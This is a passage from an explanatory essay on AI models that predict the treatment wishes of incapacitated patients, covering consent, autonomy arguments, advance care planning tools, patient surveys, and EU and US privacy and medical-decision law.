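The patient's correspondents have not consented. Nobody can ask everyone in ten years of messages, and some of them will have died. Engineers could use only the patient's side of each conversation, but that would lose some of the evidence. If a friend writes, "I'd want every machine they had, wouldn't you?" and the patient replies, "God, no", the reply can't be understood without the question.

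People have always been free to show a doctor a letter they received, and a friend who writes to someone accepts some risk that this will happen. But few friends would expect software to search everything they ever wrote. A reasonable compromise is to let the software read both sides of a conversation but show the family a friend's words only where the patient's reply makes no sense without them.

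### Children and people who never had capacity

For people who have never had capacity, the usual standard is best interests. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* examines whether software could instead predict what a child will want later. Its main case is Hannah, aged 12, who refuses a heart transplant although she will probably die within months without one. She is based on a British girl who made the news in 2008, later accepted a transplant, and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind.

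*Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes prediction as most promising for children who lack capacity now but will gain it. Even then, a prediction would inform a judgement about the child's interests but would not substitute for the child's consent. One difficulty is that the treatment may shape the later preference. A girl who receives a heart transplant may later endorse it partly because she has built a life around it, but if she dies without one, she will have no later preference about the decision.

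The paper considers such predictions inappropriate for people who will never have capacity, because nobody could check them and the person will never make an autonomous choice that they could represent. These people's present likes and dislikes still count. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, see a wider role for preference prediction in best-interests decisions.

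Parents usually consent to the use of a young child's data. Parents and doctors wrote most of that data, so a model trained on it would largely predict the parents' wishes. A 15-year-old's messages could contain evidence of her own values, but she may object most to her parents reading them.

### Can a correct prediction respect a patient's autonomy?

Suppose a model correctly predicts that Ruth would refuse a ventilator, and her doctors withhold it. Her care matches what she would have wanted, but she didn't make the decision. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that giving patients the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting their autonomy, which requires that they decide for themselves. Broström and Johansson had already questioned whether substituted judgment protects a patient's right to self-determination, whoever makes the judgment.

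Annoni supports this with a case in which a doctor reasonably believes that a patient who can still make decisions would prefer to receive a placebo without knowing it. If satisfying someone's likely preferences were enough to respect their autonomy, the doctor could give the placebo without asking. Most people would call that a violation of the patient's autonomy, so satisfying likely preferences can't be enough.

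In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) agree that autonomy is more than getting what one prefers, but they deny that the two patients are alike. The doctor could ask the competent patient, so the deception bypasses a choice the patient is able to make, whereas nobody can ask Ruth. Following the values she held while competent would respect her former autonomy more than following someone else's opinion of what is good for her.

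Earp and colleagues describe respect for autonomy as a spectrum, and argue that medicine already accepts weaker forms than specific consent given at the time. For example, people give broad consent to the storage of tissue for future research, and doctors renew prescriptions without a fresh discussion. Earp and colleagues also list emergency treatment of unconscious patients, but this example is less convincing because the usual justification is the patient's welfare.

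The reply defeats the placebo argument. Annoni is still right that a prediction is not a decision by the patient, and Earp and colleagues don't claim that it is. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. Benzinger and colleagues think this may explain why the German doctors they surveyed were so divided. A more accurate prediction supports autonomy if that means being treated in line with one's own values, but if it means being in charge, neither a prediction nor a surrogate supports it.

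The argument also applies to data. Funer and Hempeler note that patients may have preferences about how others work out their wishes. If Ruth has said that nobody may open her messages, reading them to find out whether she wants a ventilator would override one of her wishes to serve another. She made that decision herself, and a guess about what she would want is a poor reason to set it aside.

Annoni would justify these models on other grounds, namely that they could honour a patient's identity and relieve surrogates. Relief is a real benefit, but it goes to the surrogate, not to the patient whose data the hospital uses. Ruth might give up some privacy to get the right treatment, but refuse to do so if the main effect were to make her son feel better.

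### Asking patients while they can still answer

Funer and Hempeler want developers to put as much effort into helping people state their wishes as into predicting them. In advance care planning, people discuss their goals and values, often with a clinician, and record what care they would want. Software can help by explaining treatments, pointing out contradictions or reminding doctors to start the conversation.

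For *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) first observed consultations at a hospital in Taiwan, where people usually attend with relatives or friends. A social worker told them about a patient who said nothing during the consultation and chose to receive every treatment. The shocked family kept asking questions afterwards and learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient then changed the directive. A model trained on the original directive would have learned the opposite of what this patient wanted.

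PreCare is a website with three AI assistants. One interviews users about their values and asks follow-up questions, another answers medical questions from material that doctors have checked, and the third explains the consequences of each option, including the costs and what relatives would have to do. In a comparison involving 12 people, the assistants improved users' knowledge, exploration of their values and confidence in their decisions, and 92% preferred the version with them. The results are encouraging, but the test was very small and can't show whether the users' wishes will last or whether doctors will follow them.

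Another approach is to let people train a model and see what it gets wrong. The 15 participants in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* did this with an agent that recommended for or against CPR in each of five scenarios. They said the recommendation matched what they would want in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

That figure overstates how well the agent predicted participants' choices. Participants had recorded their own choice before they saw the agent's recommendation. In nine of the 65 cases, the agent recommended the opposite of that choice, and the participants then said they agreed with the recommendation. The agent matched the original choice in only 56 cases, or about 75% of all cases.

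The agent's reasons may have helped these people think, as a good doctor's might, or they may have given in to a fluent argument. The study doesn't show which. The switch could be detected only because people had answered first.

This matters for a third proposal, in which the model drafts an advance directive and the patient corrects and signs it. Ballantyne and Style suggested having a P4 "auto-fill" directives, and in *Beyond presumed autonomy* (2025), the intensive care doctors Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya proposed a similar AI-assisted "personalised living will". Signing the draft would make it the patient's own decision, which largely answers Annoni's objection. The patient would also be the first to see what the model had found, so Ruth could remove every trace of the suicide attempt before her son saw anything.

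People may sign whatever the model has filled in. Funer and Hempeler describe an algorithm that would show users what percentage of similar people choose CPR when the chance of survival is above 30%. Someone who is unsure might choose what the majority chose. Hospitals could reduce this risk by copying the order used in the study, where the patient answers first and then discusses any differences.

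Earp and colleagues point out that decades of campaigns for advance directives have had limited success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. A draft directive that takes ten minutes to correct might persuade more people to complete one. But it would not have helped S, the young woman whose family disagree about her feeding tube, unless someone had given her a reason to complete it at 26.

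### What patients and relatives say they want

Few researchers have asked patients for their views on these models. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, found only three studies. In the largest, 1,169 patients imagined losing capacity after a car accident. Of these, 78.9% said a preference predictor should be part of the decision, while 15.2% were opposed. Supporters hoped to get the treatment they wanted, to ease the burden on their relatives, or both.

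The second study interviewed 26 people who had already made decisions on someone else's behalf. Twenty-one were in favour and five against. Some objected that decisions should follow the patient's best interests, and others feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The third study was the survey of German doctors.

The 2016 survey of patients was about the PPP, not a model trained on personal archives, so we can't assume that 78.9% would also share their private messages or let a camera monitor their faces. Ruth, for example, would have answered "yes" to the survey but might refuse both.

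Studies of other medical AI suggest that people disagree about how much consent they want. In the focus groups described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some patients thought that agreeing to treatment already covered the use of AI on their data. Others wanted to give broad consent once, and some wanted to be asked every time. The patients worried more about companies outside the hospital than about their own care team.

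*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a 2026 study, asked 21 members of American patient advisory councils to rate their agreement with statements about AI from 1 to 5. They strongly agreed that all patients should be told how AI is used (4.48) and strongly disagreed with letting AI make treatment decisions alone (1.38), but were close to neutral on a right to opt out (3.33). Nearly all were white and most had a degree, so other patients may feel differently.

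### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets strict rules for most of this data. Article 9 bars organisations from processing data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, or data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Others cover care by staff bound to secrecy, protecting the vital interests of someone who can't consent, and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

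The exception for care lets a hospital use its own records to treat a patient. But it covers only necessary processing, and a hospital would struggle to show that it needed ten years of private messages. The exception for vital interests fits awkwardly, because a prediction may lead doctors to stop the treatment that is keeping the patient alive. Explicit consent given in advance is by far the safest basis for using messages. National law determines who may consent for an adult who lacks capacity.

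The law can protect inferred data as strongly as data that a person disclosed. A Lithuanian rule required some officials to publish declarations naming their partners. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers such data because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In the *Lindenapotheke* case of 2024, the court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might be buying them for somebody else. Ruth's yearly post and her support for a charity could therefore become health data once software used them to infer a suicide attempt.

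The Court has also read "manifestly made public" narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that users make their posts and "likes" public in this sense only if they have knowingly chosen settings that open them to an unlimited number of people, so posts limited to friends don't qualify. Almost any personal archive contains at least one sensitive item, and the Court added that one is enough to bring a whole mixed set of data under the prohibition if a company collects it without separating it.

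In 2024 the Court decided another case against Meta, brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. It held that Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not entitle the company to process other data about his orientation. By the same reasoning, a patient's blog about her cancer does not entitle a P4 to process the rest of her medical history.

Recordings of voice and face come under the EU's AI Act as well as the GDPR. The GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when it is used to identify someone, but a score for pain or depression would be specially protected anyway, as health data. The AI Act adds rules for "emotion recognition systems", which it defines as AI that infers people's emotions *or intentions* from biometric data. Software that looked for reluctance in a patient's voice would probably qualify. A pain detector would not, because the Act's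 preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Software that analyses written messages would not qualify either, because the European Commission's guidelines do not treat text as biometric data.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not protect patients, because the hospital is not their workplace, but it could apply to nurses, whom a bedside camera would also film. The European Commission reads the medical exception narrowly, so a hospital would be wise to exclude its staff from the software's analysis.

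Where emotion recognition is legal, the Act classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including emotion recognition, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

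Since August 2026, hospitals have had a separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them. An unconscious patient cannot take this in, so hospitals would have to tell the patient beforehand or tell the surrogate.

### American law

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. Its main health privacy rules, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), apply to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data for them, so protection depends on who holds the data.

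| Data | Usual holder | Does HIPAA apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chart | Hospital | Yes |
| Voice or video recorded for care | Hospital | Yes |
| Posts and private messages | Social media or phone company | No |
| Conversations with a consumer chatbot | AI company | Usually not |
| Messages copied into the chart for a treatment decision | Hospital | Yes, for that copy |

HIPAA lets a hospital use a patient's records for treatment without asking permission, so a hospital could probably run a predictor on its own charts. Using identifiable records for research on a new predictor generally requires the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. A surrogate with legal authority over health decisions can see the records relevant to those decisions, so Ruth's son might learn of her suicide attempt from an old psychiatric note, whatever happened to her messages. HIPAA protects records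 for 50 years after death, but the GDPR does not cover the dead.

The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry private messages from disclosing their contents unless the sender or a recipient consents. Most states have also adopted a model law on digital property that lets someone acting with a power of attorney obtain the contents of messages from a company only if the document expressly grants that power. Ruth could withhold it from her son and give it to her brother. These rules bind the company but do little to stop a relative who knows the passcode to her phone from reading her messages.

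Federal law lets anyone taking part in a conversation record it, but California and several other states require everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. Illinois's biometric law, the best known, requires companies to get a written release before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face, and people can sue companies that don't. But the law excludes information "captured from a patient in a health care setting", so it would not protect Ruth in hospital.

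Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, fills some gaps in HIPAA. It covers health data that companies infer from other information, including with machine learning. Companies need consent to collect more of this data than a service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. A company that built P4s for customers in Washington would have to comply. A hospital's HIPAA records are exempt, and people in many other states have no comparable protection.

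### What would a predicted wish count for?

No known statute gives a model's prediction legal standing of its own. A valid advance directive that fits the situation would normally override the prediction. Without one, a prediction could at most be evidence for the surrogate or doctors who decide.

The weight of that evidence would vary by country. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, doctors decide in the patient's best interests and must consider past wishes, values and beliefs, especially written statements. Under German law, the patient's representative must determine the presumed will from "concrete indications", such as earlier statements and religious or ethical convictions. A quotation from the patient's own messages fits that description well, while a PPP's estimate from her age and education hardly does. Sharadin's complaint about judging individuals by their group therefore has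 some support in law.

Rid and Wendler considered making the prediction a default. Doctors would follow a weak default unless the surrogate objected, and a strong one unless there were compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values. A strong default would take power from surrogates and would probably need new legislation in most places. Funer and Hempeler mention a proposal to give an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate. Under present law, a doctor, guardian, committee or court would have to make that decision.

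European data law may also limit how far doctors can rely on a score. The GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If courts extended this ruling from loans to hospitals, it would not be enough for a doctor to sign off every prediction without looking at the evidence.

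American courts have already had to decide what informal remarks prove. In 1990 the Supreme Court held in *Cruzan* that a state may demand "clear and convincing" evidence of a patient's wishes before anyone withdraws a feeding tube. Two years earlier New York's highest court had applied such a standard to Mary O'Connor, a 77-year-old who had said several times, after caring for dying relatives, that she would not want machines to keep her alive. The court found these remarks too general and ordered tube feeding. (New York relaxed its rules in 2010.)

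Florida's courts reached a different result for Terri Schiavo, whose situation was very similar to S.'s. She was 26 when her heart stopped in 1990, and her husband and parents later fought over whether to remove her feeding tube. In 2000 a judge found clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted it removed, based on remarks she had made to her husband and two of his relatives. Her parents contested the ruling until she died in 2005.

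A dated message in Terri Schiavo's own words might have helped that judge. A probability from a P4 would have been much less useful, because her parents' lawyers could not have used it to test what she said, when she said it, and whether she meant it. If she had corrected and signed a directive drafted by a model, it would have been stronger than either, provided it met the state's formal requirements. These concern signatures and witnesses, and generally not who or what wrote the first draft.

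According to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, doctors in Singapore do not have to follow a signed advance care plan or an appointed proxy's instructions about resuscitation, and must consider the patient's best interests.
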